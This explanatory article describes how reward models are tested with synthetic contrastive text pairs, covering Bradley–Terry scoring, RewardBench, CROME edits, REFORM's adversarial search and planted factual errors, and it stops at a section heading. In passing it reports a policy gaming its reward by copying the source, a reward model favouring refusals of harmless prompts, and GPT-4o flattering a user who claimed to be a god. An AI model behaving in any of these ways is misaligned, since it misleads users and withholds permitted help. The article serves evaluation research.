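# Testing reward models with synthetic contrastive text pairs

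## What a reward model does and how a pair of texts can test it

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate reply and returns a number that stands in for a human judgement of the reply's quality. Some versions take two replies and pick the better one. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among their outputs, in quantities that no team of human readers could handle. Mistakes in the scoring can end up in the finished model, so the reward model needs to be tested too.

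One such check uses synthetic pairs of texts, in which a person or a language model writes at least one of the two texts for the test. For example, a tester takes a correct summary of a news article, writes a second version with one wrong date, and runs both through the reward model. If the faulty version scores as high as the correct one, the model has missed the error. The same procedure works, at least in principle, for other qualities, such as how well a reply fits a particular user or how appealing a film description is.

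### Training a policy and picking from samples

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays it out, developers begin with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and they fit a reward model to those choices. Finally they train the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

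total reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply and r the reward model's score. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts.

A language model can also make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model receives two replies and a written principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. Training then proceeds as before and is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while machine-made ones are consistent but biased. Test pairs written by a language model could also be biased.

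Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of a reward model that leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws N replies to one prompt, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. If four replies score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the reply that scored 0.7. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, often rely on related techniques.

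### Scalar models, classifiers and judges

The standard reward model is a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model converts its internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A reward model instead has a small linear layer that converts the representation at the last token into a single number. Developers fit the model to pairs of replies, usually in one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A reply may lose points for a factual error, its tone or its length, but the number doesn't show which. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this opacity among the main weaknesses of the design.

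Other scorers are classifiers, which learn from labels on individual examples rather than from rankings. An entailment scorer estimates whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the premise is a source document and the hypothesis is a generated summary, the probability of entailment can serve as a score for the summary's factual consistency. Outcome reward models also learn from labels on individual examples, and they estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem ends in the right answer.

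A generative judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to compare or grade texts in words. It typically receives instructions, the user's question and two replies, then produces a short explanation and a verdict, A or B. The judge can also provide a numerical score. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, scores reply A using the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to the token "A". The explanation makes a judge easier to inspect than a scalar model, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Lambert cites studies in which language models judged inconsistently and favoured their own replies, and he reports that generative judges tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests of reward modelling.

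*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) also lists implicit reward models. Some training methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer. The trained policy can then be used as a scorer itself. A text scores well if the trained policy assigns it a much higher probability than the starting model did.

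### Why one score carries little information

Scalar reward models usually learn through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can take any value, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A), gives

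P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose reply A scores 2.0 and reply B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person would pick A. A difference of 3.0 gives about 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

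For training, developers take pairs in which a person has already picked one reply, and minimise the average of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, if the person picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Lowering the average loss raises the scores of chosen replies relative to those of rejected ones.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 also give 73% and the same loss. The amount added to both scores can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both replies in a training pair answer the same prompt and anything the prompt alone contributes cancels out. A poem that scores 2.0 is therefore not necessarily better of its kind than tax advice that scores 1.0, and a score of 2.0 alone does not establish that a reply is good. Training directly shapes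 the difference in score between two replies to the same prompt, so the pair is the natural unit for a test.

The argument for testing with pairs is weaker for an entailment scorer, because it outputs a probability that a tester can compare with labelled data one text at a time. A pair still helps, since it can keep subject, length and vocabulary nearly constant while changing the facts.

### The terms of the test

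A contrastive pair consists of two texts for the same task that differ, by design, in one chosen quality. The ranking that the builder had in mind is the intended order. It is a plan until somebody checks it, because an edit can fail to make a text worse or can change something else along the way. The text that should score higher is the chosen text and the other is the rejected text, as in preference training. The basic result is ranking accuracy:

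ranking accuracy = pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected) / all pairs

A tie counts as a failure, and a scorer that assigns random scores reaches 50%. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so scores of 2.00 against 1.99 count the same as 2.00 against 1.00.

An invariance pair serves as a control. Its two texts differ only in something that should not affect the score, such as whether they use bullet points or plain paragraphs. Neither text is the chosen one, so the tester measures the difference between the two scores instead of ranking accuracy.

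### Where the method came from

The idea came from research on text classifiers, using models that are now outdated. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. It had learned cues that often appear alongside praise or criticism but don't express either, such as mentions of a film's genre, and those cues remained after the rewriting. Training the network on both kinds of review raised its accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the rewritten ones.

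The same study found a shortcut that matters for entailment scorers. A network given only the hypothesis still labelled 69% of pairs correctly, even though entailment is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis. When Kaushik and colleagues trained such a network on the original and edited hypotheses together, its accuracy fell to about chance.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made the exercise a general recommendation in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked the experts behind a dataset to make small changes to its test items that change the right answer, such as editing a caption about two dogs in a photograph to say three. On ten datasets, models did worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues wrote that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal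 a defect but cannot confirm that a model has grasped the task, because nobody can write out every nearby variant.

They also advised against automating the work, because a program that can edit a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, must in most cases already be able to do the task. Current language models have weakened this objection, since they can make many such edits on request. The objection still partly holds because the model that writes a pair may share the blind spots of the reward model being tested.

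*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to reward models by pairing instructions that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Each answer is good for one of the two questions, so a reward model can't use fluency to tell which answer matches. Reward models with 7 billion parameters scored the matching answer higher for a given question in 53.6% of cases, and the matching question higher for a given answer in 49.4%. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority on 100 items, were right about 82% of the time on both tasks.

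*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) followed a year later, and Lambert's book calls it the first benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The reward model scores the two replies separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy on earlier test sets of human preferences had a ceiling of 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with each other. Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one reply, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

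Only part of *RewardBench* consists of contrastive pairs in the strict sense. The code items pair a correct program with a buggy one that often differs by only one or two tokens. Some of the easy chat items pair replies from GPT-4 Turbo with replies from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and those texts differ in almost everything. The best open model in the paper scored 89.0 overall but 76.8 on the harder chat items. Newer benchmarks include RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

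### Detecting, ignoring and surviving optimisation

High ranking accuracy is direct evidence only that the scorer detects the quality being tested, not that it ignores everything else or that a policy can safely train against it. Even then, the scorer can rank the texts correctly for a bad reason. If the chosen texts are always longer, a scorer that rewards length will pass. An unintended difference like this is an artefact of the pairs.

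*RewardBench* shows that a reward model's accuracy can differ widely between two sets of pairs. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91.9% of one set of chat pairs correctly, but only 31.3% of another set, in which the rejected text was a well-written answer to a similar but different prompt. Random scores would have ranked about 50% correctly. The model's scores evidently depended on something other than fit to the prompt, quite possibly polish, which happened to coincide with the better reply in the first set.

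Whether a scorer ignores what it should is a separate question, as the safety items illustrate. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which Lambert and colleagues tested as an implicit reward model, ranked 80.5% of pairs correctly when the prompt was dangerous and a refusal was the right reply. It ranked only 41.6% correctly when the prompt was harmless but contained alarming words, and an answer was the right reply. Together, these results suggest that the model simply favours refusals, though a tester who used only the dangerous prompts would have concluded that it detects danger. Pairs that all favour the same kind of reply cannot separate these explanations, so a test also needs mirrored pairs or invariance pairs.

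Safety under optimisation is the hardest of the three to assess with a pair test. The tester chooses the texts in a pair, but a policy in training produces texts that no tester wrote, and the optimiser steers it towards those that score highest, including any that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N selection also favours overrated replies, though on a smaller scale, and a larger N makes it more likely that one will appear and be selected. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without the improvement that the score should measure.

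After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became so flattering that it endorsed one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to being accurate. A reward model with that bias could still rank most ordinary pairs correctly, because the supportive reply is usually also the accurate one. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, since the reward is a learned model that only approximates the real goal. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues described studying how *RewardBench* scores relate to usefulness in RLHF as a crucial next step. The first experiments, on best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, were still under way.

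## How contrastive pairs are generated and checked

To build a contrastive pair, a tester needs two texts and a reason to expect one to score higher. The reason can come from the prompts that produced the texts, an edit, a change of instruction, or a label added later. The choice of method affects how closely the texts match and how often the intended order is wrong. Researchers developed most of these methods to produce training data for reward models, but testers can use them too.

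### Asking for a good version and a bad one

The simplest method is to ask a language model for both texts. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made two prompts from the opening of a dialogue. The prompts differed only in a short description of the reply, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. They used the reply to the first prompt as the chosen text and the reply to the second as the rejected text, without scoring either.

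Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing such prompts. The first prompt should be more likely than the second to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible so that the replies don't differ in other ways. They found that matching the wording often deserved more attention than strengthening the contrast.

The main alternative to contrasting prompts was to sample two replies from one prompt and let a language model pick the better one. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about somebody. Both replies from the single prompt went along with this, yet the labelling model assigned a 58% probability to the second being better. With contrasting prompts, one reply advised against making the claim and the other encouraged it. The larger difference between the texts makes the label more reliable but also makes the pair easier to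 rank, so a scorer that ranks it correctly might still fail on two replies of similar quality.

The advantage also depends on the labelling model. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the training data, human raters favoured the policy trained with contrasting prompts by 5.62 to 3.38 for harmlessness, on a scale where 4.5 each is a tie. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were closer, at 4.71 to 4.29. Both labelling models were LLaMA models from 2023, and current models are much better at labelling.

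Asking for a worse response gives little control over which quality gets worse. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) uses one prompt that requests a "top-notch" response worth 10 out of 10 and another that requests a response with a lower score. The generator could leave out facts, write less or be rude, so the pair differs in general quality and shows little about any one part of it. The generator might also ignore the request and write two equally good responses.

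*PopAlign* (2024) adds contrasts between models, such as a larger and a smaller one, and between pipelines, such as one with a refinement step and one without. Neither kind of contrast requires a deliberately bad reply. However, replies from two models usually differ in tone and length as well as quality.

### Giving the writer different information

A tester can also request a good text both times but change the information given to the generator. For example, the tester could supply a news article in one call and a copy with a different date in the other, and request a faithful summary each time. The second summary would contain an error when checked against the real article, but it should read as smoothly as the first. To test personalisation, the tester could supply the user's profile in one call and a stranger's profile, or none, in the other.

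This method fails when the information makes no difference. If neither summary mentions the date, both are correct and the pair has no valid order. Similarly, a generator without the profile may still guess the user's tastes, especially common ones. The tester can search the summaries for the altered date, but must read the personalised texts to see whether the profile had any effect. Since the generator writes each text from scratch, the two will also differ in wording and in the details they include.

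### Editing one quality at a time

Editing an existing text keeps most of its wording. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) use this approach in CROME, a pipeline described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit text from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs.

For each prompt, Gemini first names five qualities that should determine the score, which the paper calls causal attributes. When a user asked for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Gemini then rewrites the better reply five times, making one quality worse each time, and the poorer reply five times, improving one quality each time. Each rewrite is paired with its original, which should rank above a degraded version and below an improved one.

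CROME also creates neutral pairs, by placing two replies to one question under an unrelated question. For instance, two answers about the themes of a 17th-century comedy appear under a question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer is any use there, so the intended result is a tie. These are invariance pairs, and the training loss for them is

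tie loss = −½ · [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when d is zero.

The edits and neutral pairs expand the dataset to about 21 times its original size, and a filter then cuts it to about 3.5 times the original. The filter uses a baseline reward model trained only on the original pairs. It keeps a new pair if the baseline's predicted probability that the chosen text wins is more than 0.2 away from the intended label, which is 1 if the chosen text should win and 0.5 for a tie. For example, the filter drops a pair labeled 1 if the baseline gives the chosen text a 90% chance of winning, but keeps it if the baseline gives 60%.

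The filter makes sense for training because it removes pairs that the reward model already handles, but it is risky for testing. A filtered test set would be unusually hard for the baseline and for models like it. The filter can also increase the share of mislabeled pairs. If an edit fails and the "degraded" reply is better, a sound baseline will score that reply higher, and the filter will keep the pair because the scores contradict the intended order. CROME has separate verification steps, which are even more necessary for testing than for training.

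The global warming example shows how hard it is to change only one quality. The accuracy edit introduces several errors, including that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that global warming has one major cause, and a scorer needs to detect only one of them. The clarity edit deletes the explanation of how the gases trap heat, so it also makes the answer less complete. The conciseness edit adds filler and a claim that cleared land reflects more sunlight, which contradicts the previous sentence. A scorer could give that version a lower score for the contradiction without being sensitive to its length.

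Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that editing one feature also changes others, and they use the neutral pairs partly to compensate. They also tried rewriting the poorer reply to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, but the content didn't match perfectly.

Removing a quality also seems to be harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini graded rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave direct rewriting 9.38 and 9.44, respectively, for adding a quality, but 7.97 and 8.43 for removing one. An evidence-guided method raised the removal scores to 9.32 and 9.19. If a tester creates rejected texts by simply asking a model to remove a quality from good texts, some of that quality may therefore remain.

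*RATE* (2024) deals with side effects by rewriting each text twice. A language model changes the target attribute, then changes it back. The scores did not return to their original values, which shows that the rewrites had changed more than the target. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second, since both carry traces of the rewriting model.

Training results are indirect evidence that the intended order is correct in most of CROME's pairs. A pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench with the CROME data and 81.2% without it. Pairs with mostly wrong labels would be unlikely to produce such gains. The choice of editor also matters, since accuracy was 85.2% with a weaker one, Gemma-3-27B-IT. But training can still work with a share of bad pairs that would distort a test.

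### A film pitch edited three ways

An invented example makes the side effects easier to see. Suppose that a recommendation system has this description of a film:

> Cold Lantern follows Ines, a retired lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from her missing brother. She sails north to look for him and discovers a teenage stowaway on board. The film runs for 94 minutes and has almost no dialogue.

A viewer has asked for a sea story short enough for a weeknight. The chosen text is a faithful pitch of 48 words:

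> You wanted a sea story short enough for a weeknight, and Cold Lantern is 94 minutes long. A retired lighthouse keeper finds a letter from her missing brother and sails north after him, with a teenage stowaway aboard. There is little dialogue, and you mostly hear the sea.

The first edit replaces "brother" with "husband", which changes one fact and keeps the length, structure and tailoring the same. But the film now sounds like a love story, which could make it more or less appealing to this viewer. Changing 94 minutes to 194 could cause more trouble, because the film would also be too long for a weeknight, and a scorer could spot the clash without looking at the description.

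The second edit removes the tailoring, so the pitch opens with "Cold Lantern takes 94 minutes." and continues as before. The new version has 37 words and no longer addresses the viewer as "you". A scorer that favors long or friendly texts would therefore rank the pair correctly without using any information about the viewer. A better edit would begin "If you are looking for something to watch one evening soon, Cold Lantern takes 94 minutes." This keeps the length at 48 words and still addresses the viewer, but is not tailored to the request.

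The third edit flattens the prose:

> You wanted a sea story short enough for a weeknight, and Cold Lantern runs 94 minutes. A retired lighthouse keeper finds a letter from her missing brother and sails north to look for him. A teenage stowaway is on the boat. The film has almost no dialogue.

This version also has 48 words, but in four sentences instead of three. It is closer to the description than the original because it repeats "almost no dialogue" and drops the line about the sea doing the talking, which the description doesn't support. An entailment scorer could reasonably score it higher. The original still ranks higher for appeal, as intended, but may rank lower for factual consistency, so the tester has to state which quality the pair is for.

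### Keeping the replies and changing the instruction

A tester can keep two replies without editing them and change only the question. If reply A suits the first question and reply B suits the second, the correct ranking reverses between the questions. Any general preference for A's style will then push the reward model toward the correct ranking on the first question and the wrong one on the second.

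Contrast Instructions, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, pairs instructions that are similar but differ in meaning, such as questions about subtractive and additive primary colours. The instructions come from four existing datasets, which cover Stack Exchange questions, machine translation, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. Shen and colleagues used a model that turns sentences into vectors to find instructions with similar meanings. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The lower limit excludes unrelated instructions, and the upper limit excludes instructions that mean the same thing.

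On average, the reward models picked the matching reply 53.6% of the time, ranging from 47.7% on news summaries to 60.1% on tweets, while people scored between 78% and 89%. Two changes to training and scoring raised the models' average only to 57.3%. The test design is still current, although the models are now out of date.

The near-chance result for matching an instruction to a given reply is weaker evidence about the models, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Shen and colleagues expected worse results on this measure for a similar reason.

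The method fails if both replies suit both instructions. In one paraphrase item, both tweets predict that EJ Manuel will be the first quarterback picked in a draft, and the two paraphrases differ mainly in how chatty they are, so each would also be a fair paraphrase of the other tweet. Items like this may be one reason the human judges were wrong about one time in six.

### Editing by rule

A short program can make some edits without a language model, such as swapping two names, changing a number, deleting a sentence or removing bullet points. The tester knows exactly what changed and can repeat the edit on thousands of texts. Because the program follows rules about characters and words, it is better suited to changing facts and formatting than appeal or tone.

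The largest collection in these sources is reWordBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025). Srivastava and colleagues, who rebuilt it because the data was not public, report that it applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench items, most of them by rule. Some add quotation marks around a text or spaces around its punctuation. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program. Others introduce typing errors or rename the variables in code. These edits should not change which reply is better, so the tester compares ranking accuracy before and after.

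The claim that such edits preserve meaning also needs checking. One edit deletes a random word, and if that word is "not", the sentence's meaning reverses. Another encodes the prompt with a simple cipher, so a scorer could fail because it can't decode the prompt.

*DynaCF* (2026) aims to train reward models that rely less on surface cues. It edits text with rules instead of letting a language model edit it freely. It replaces words and normalises the text, then discards any version that differs too much from the original. For mathematics and code, the edited version must also keep elements such as numbers. A check like this can stop an edit from changing the answer to a calculation, but it would miss a change from "more than 5" to "less than 5".

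### Searching for texts that the scorer misranks

The methods described so far can produce texts without using the scorer under test. REFORM, a method introduced by Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, uses the scorer to guide the writing towards a good reply with a low score or a bad reply with a high one.

To find an underrated good reply, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write replies of the preferred kind. At each step, the policy proposes its five most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished reply with each of these tokens added, and the search picks the token that minimises

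r(x, reply so far + token) − α · log π(token)

Here π(token) is the policy's probability for the token and α sets the weight given to fluency. The 2025 paper has a plus sign in the middle of the formula, which would favour improbable tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a later version of the work, corrects it to a minus. The reward model's scores for partial replies are only a rough guide, because it was trained on complete ones.

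The search for overrated bad replies starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and looks for replies that the reward model scores highly. A search succeeds if it finds a new good reply that scores below the original rejected reply, or a new bad reply that scores above the original chosen reply.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models based on Mistral 7B, using two datasets about harmful requests. They compared it with random edits and with a language model that changed named attributes. Both alternatives found overrated bad replies but not underrated good ones, while REFORM found both. It still missed some overrated bad replies. Considering ten or more tokens at each step found more of them but made the texts less readable. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the later version also found failures that exploited a multilingual weakness, which the Mistral models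 did not show and a tester working from a list of attributes could easily have missed.

Some of the successes are doubtful. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. REFORM produced a refusal that scored −3.56, while a rejected reply that suggested dirt or cat litter scored 0.73. But the refusal is full of garbled words, such as "rabbbiath", and the request is fairly mild, so the low score is not obviously a mistake. Gemini checked whether the new replies were still as harmless or harmful as the originals, not whether they were good.

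If a search looks for pairs that a reward model ranks incorrectly, that model's ranking accuracy on the pairs it finds is not meaningful, because the model gets every one wrong by construction. The tester can instead report how often the search succeeds, or test another reward model on the same pairs.

Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward models with corrected failures generated from 5% of the training pairs. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The later version of the paper reports that robustness to edits such as added length and misspelt harmful words improved by 35 to 45% on average, although capitalised words were an exception. A different language model made those edits, so the gain extends beyond the texts the search had found. However, the original models misranked about a third of ordinary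 pairs, and failures may be harder to find in a stronger reward model.

### Sampling first and sorting afterwards

The last method pairs replies that were not deliberately written to contrast. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) describes the usual way to make synthetic preference data, in which a language model picks the better of two replies to each prompt. If the task has a checkable answer, the tester can instead sample many solutions and pair a correct one with an incorrect one.

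Sampled correct and incorrect solutions are ordinary model output, so they resemble the text a reward model scores in use more closely than deliberately spoiled replies do. These pairs are also the hardest to interpret, because a correct solution might be shorter, tidier or more confident than an incorrect one, and the reward model could be responding to any of those differences. Sampling both solutions from one model removes differences between models, and the tester can select pairs of similar length, but many other differences will remain.

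Labels can also mislead, because they record only which reply is better. In one example from Pathmanathan and Huang, a user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank, and both the chosen and the rejected reply give advice. Ranking this pair correctly does not show that a reward model can recognise a harmless reply.

### Checking the intended order

The general check that needs the fewest resources is to have a second language model read both texts and pick the better one. *PopAlign* uses the term "contrast accuracy" for how well the intended rankings match a trusted model's preferences. Low contrast accuracy suggests that the generator often failed to follow its instructions.

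The check works best if the second model is given the source document and a narrow question. A current model should easily judge whether the film description supports the word "husband", but if it is asked which pitch is more appealing, it may have the same biases as the scorer under test, especially if the two are related. Discarding every pair on which the second model disagrees will also remove some valid but difficult pairs, which makes the test easier.

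A second model can also miss side effects. *RATE* notes that reading a rewrite helps confirm that the target attribute changed but is less effective at revealing unintended changes in grammar or tone. Asking separately what else changed, or taking simple measurements such as word count, may help.

Answer matching and code execution give firmer evidence where they apply. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs both versions on test inputs, and the chosen version should pass while the rejected one fails. Neither method uses a judge, so a judge's preferences can't bias the results. But answer matching accepts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, and it may reject 0.5 when the answer key has ½. Code execution finds only the bugs that the test inputs trigger. Neither method can help with the film pitches, except perhaps to confirm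 that a number matches the source.

A similarity threshold measures how much the texts differ, not which one is better. A minimum can catch an editor that rewrote the whole reply when the task was to change one fact. The "husband" edit changes one word in 48 and would pass almost any minimum. Replacing "missing" with "lost" would also pass, though it leaves the pitch as accurate as before. An upper limit on similarity, like the one in Contrast Instructions, removes near-duplicates, but it would also remove many of the best factual edits.

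Human readers can judge qualities that no program can measure and notice side effects nobody thought to look for. They should see the texts in random order, without knowing which one the builder intended to be better. For personalisation, the best judge is the user, since anyone else has to guess from the profile. Readers may miss a small factual error if they don't compare the text with its source. They might also disagree about the flattened film pitch, in which case the tester can drop the pair or report the split.

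Because reading takes time, an audit usually covers a sample. With 100 items, the human accuracy of about 82% on Contrast Instructions has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. If an audit of 100 randomly chosen pairs finds none in the wrong order, the error rate in the full set could still be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

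## Factual consistency: pairs with and without an error

A factual pair needs an outside standard, because fluency and tone don't show whether a statement is correct. The standard can be a source document, such as the article being summarized, or facts about the world. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) calls a summary consistent if the source entails every statement in it, whether or not the source is correct.

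### Support from a source and truth in the world

Suppose a travel article misprints the height of Mount Everest as 8,949 metres instead of 8,849. A summary that gives 8,949 is consistent with the article but false, while one that gives 8,849 is true but inconsistent with the article. If a tester pairs these summaries, which one should score higher depends on whether the test measures consistency with the article or truth.

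Other pairs differ only in consistency with the article or only in truth. If a tester adds to a faithful summary that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit in 1953, the new version is less consistent because the article doesn't mention them, but the addition is true. In a pair that differs only in truth, one summary could mention only the border and the other only the misprinted height. The article supports both summaries, but only the one about the border is true.

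Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort statements by whether the evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them undetermined. The article contradicts the height of 8,849 metres and leaves the 1953 ascent undetermined. To test consistency, the tester has to give the reward model the source. A model that receives only a question and an answer can use its training to judge whether the answer is true, but not whether it is consistent with the source.

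### From a source and a sentence to a score

With the source as premise and the generated text as hypothesis, an entailment scorer usually produces three raw outputs, a for entailment, b for neutral and c for contradiction, and converts them into probabilities. The score is

P(entailment) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

If a faithful sentence produces outputs of 3, 1 and 0, its score is 20.1 / 23.8, or about 0.84. If the tester plants an error and the outputs change to 0, 1 and 3, the score falls to about 0.04. Outputs of 0, 3 and 1 also give 0.04, so the tester needs the other two probabilities to tell a contradiction from an addition that the source never mentions.

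Kryściński and colleagues built FactCC, a scorer that classifies each summary sentence as either consistent or inconsistent with the whole source. Comparing each one with a single source sentence is not enough, because a summary sentence may combine several source sentences, and a pronoun in the source may refer to somebody named earlier.

A longer text also needs a rule for combining the results. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) splits medical notes into short claims and calculates two proportions:

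precision = claims in the new text that the source entails / all claims in the new text

recall = claims in the source that the new text entails / all claims in the source

Precision, the proportion of a text's claims that are supported, can hide an error in a long text. A text with four claims, one of them unsupported, has a precision of 0.75. If the writer adds six supported claims, precision rises to 0.9 although the error is still there. A scorer could use the lowest claim score instead, but then one misjudged claim would give a correct text a low score.

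### Why copying the source scores well

Any sentence in a document follows from that document, so an entailment scorer should give a copied sentence a score close to 1. FactCC's training data reinforces this by including unaltered source sentences labeled "consistent".

If a recommendation system returned the description of *Cold Lantern* word for word, its pitch would have perfect precision and recall. The single sentence "The film runs for 94 minutes and has almost no dialogue" would also have perfect precision, but low recall. The tailored pitch could score lower than either, because the description doesn't support its line about hearing the sea. A policy trained on an entailment score alone can therefore raise its score by copying.

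Copying can also spoil a test. If the chosen text is a source sentence and the rejected text is the same sentence with one new word, a scorer that only counts words shared with the source will rank the pair correctly. The tester can instead pair a correct paraphrase with a near-copy that contains an error, so that counting shared words favors the wrong text. For example, the chosen text could be "A former lighthouse keeper goes to sea in search of her brother", and the rejected text "She sails south to look for him and discovers a teenage stowaway on board".

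### Kinds of planted error

The table shows the main kinds of error applied to the film description. The difficulties are estimates based on how much of the source a scorer has to understand, not measured rates.

| Error | Source | Planted version | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity from outside the source | a letter from her missing brother | a letter from her missing husband | Low, because "husband" appears nowhere in the source |
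| Entity from inside the source | Ines finds a letter | The stowaway finds a letter | Higher, because both characters are in the source |
| Number | 94 minutes | 97 minutes | Low if the scorer compares digits |
| Negation | She sails north | She does not sail north | Moderate, because most of the words still match |
| Relation | sails north to look for him | sails north to escape from him | Higher, because the people and the direction are right |
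| Unsupported addition | no mention of awards | The film won a festival prize | High without the source, since the claim is plausible |

*GO FIGURE* (2020) calls an error intrinsic if it misuses an entity from the source and extrinsic if it brings in an entity from elsewhere. It swaps entities only within a type, such as one organisation for another. FactCC's rules were looser, and one of them turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a scorer can reject without looking at the source.

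Even a fluent edit can contradict the text around it. In one example from *CLIFF* (2021), the original summary is about an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" that is now recovering. Replacing Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place in the article, gives a believable error. When a language model filled in the blanks instead, it wrote that the owl was "found dead in London", which contradicts the rest of the sentence, where the owl is recuperating well. Testers can check for such contradictions by running the scorer without the source. If it still ranks consistency pairs correctly well above chance, the rejected texts probably contain clues that don't depend on the source.

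A language model can insert subtler errors than a rule can, but the instruction has to ask for factual errors only. In one example from *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the model makes a summary worse in both coverage and accuracy. That is useful for training a general reward model, but in a factual test the scorer could prefer the original for its coverage rather than its accuracy.

The position of an error matters too. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false statements into the rejected copy and similar but correct statements at the same points in the chosen copy, so that the presence of an insertion would not reveal which copy was which. With a parallel set for harmful content, this produced 7,200 pairs.

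GPT-4o, as a generative judge, became less accurate as the responses grew longer, even though longer responses contained more false statements, about one per 1,000 tokens. It missed more errors in the middle than at either end. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model, was less affected by length but was most accurate when the error came near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that training teaches the model to focus on the end because the differences in ordinary preference pairs tend to come late. GPT-4o also wrote the false statements for the factual pairs, so they may not represent the errors it is worst at detecting.

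### What the early rule-made errors missed

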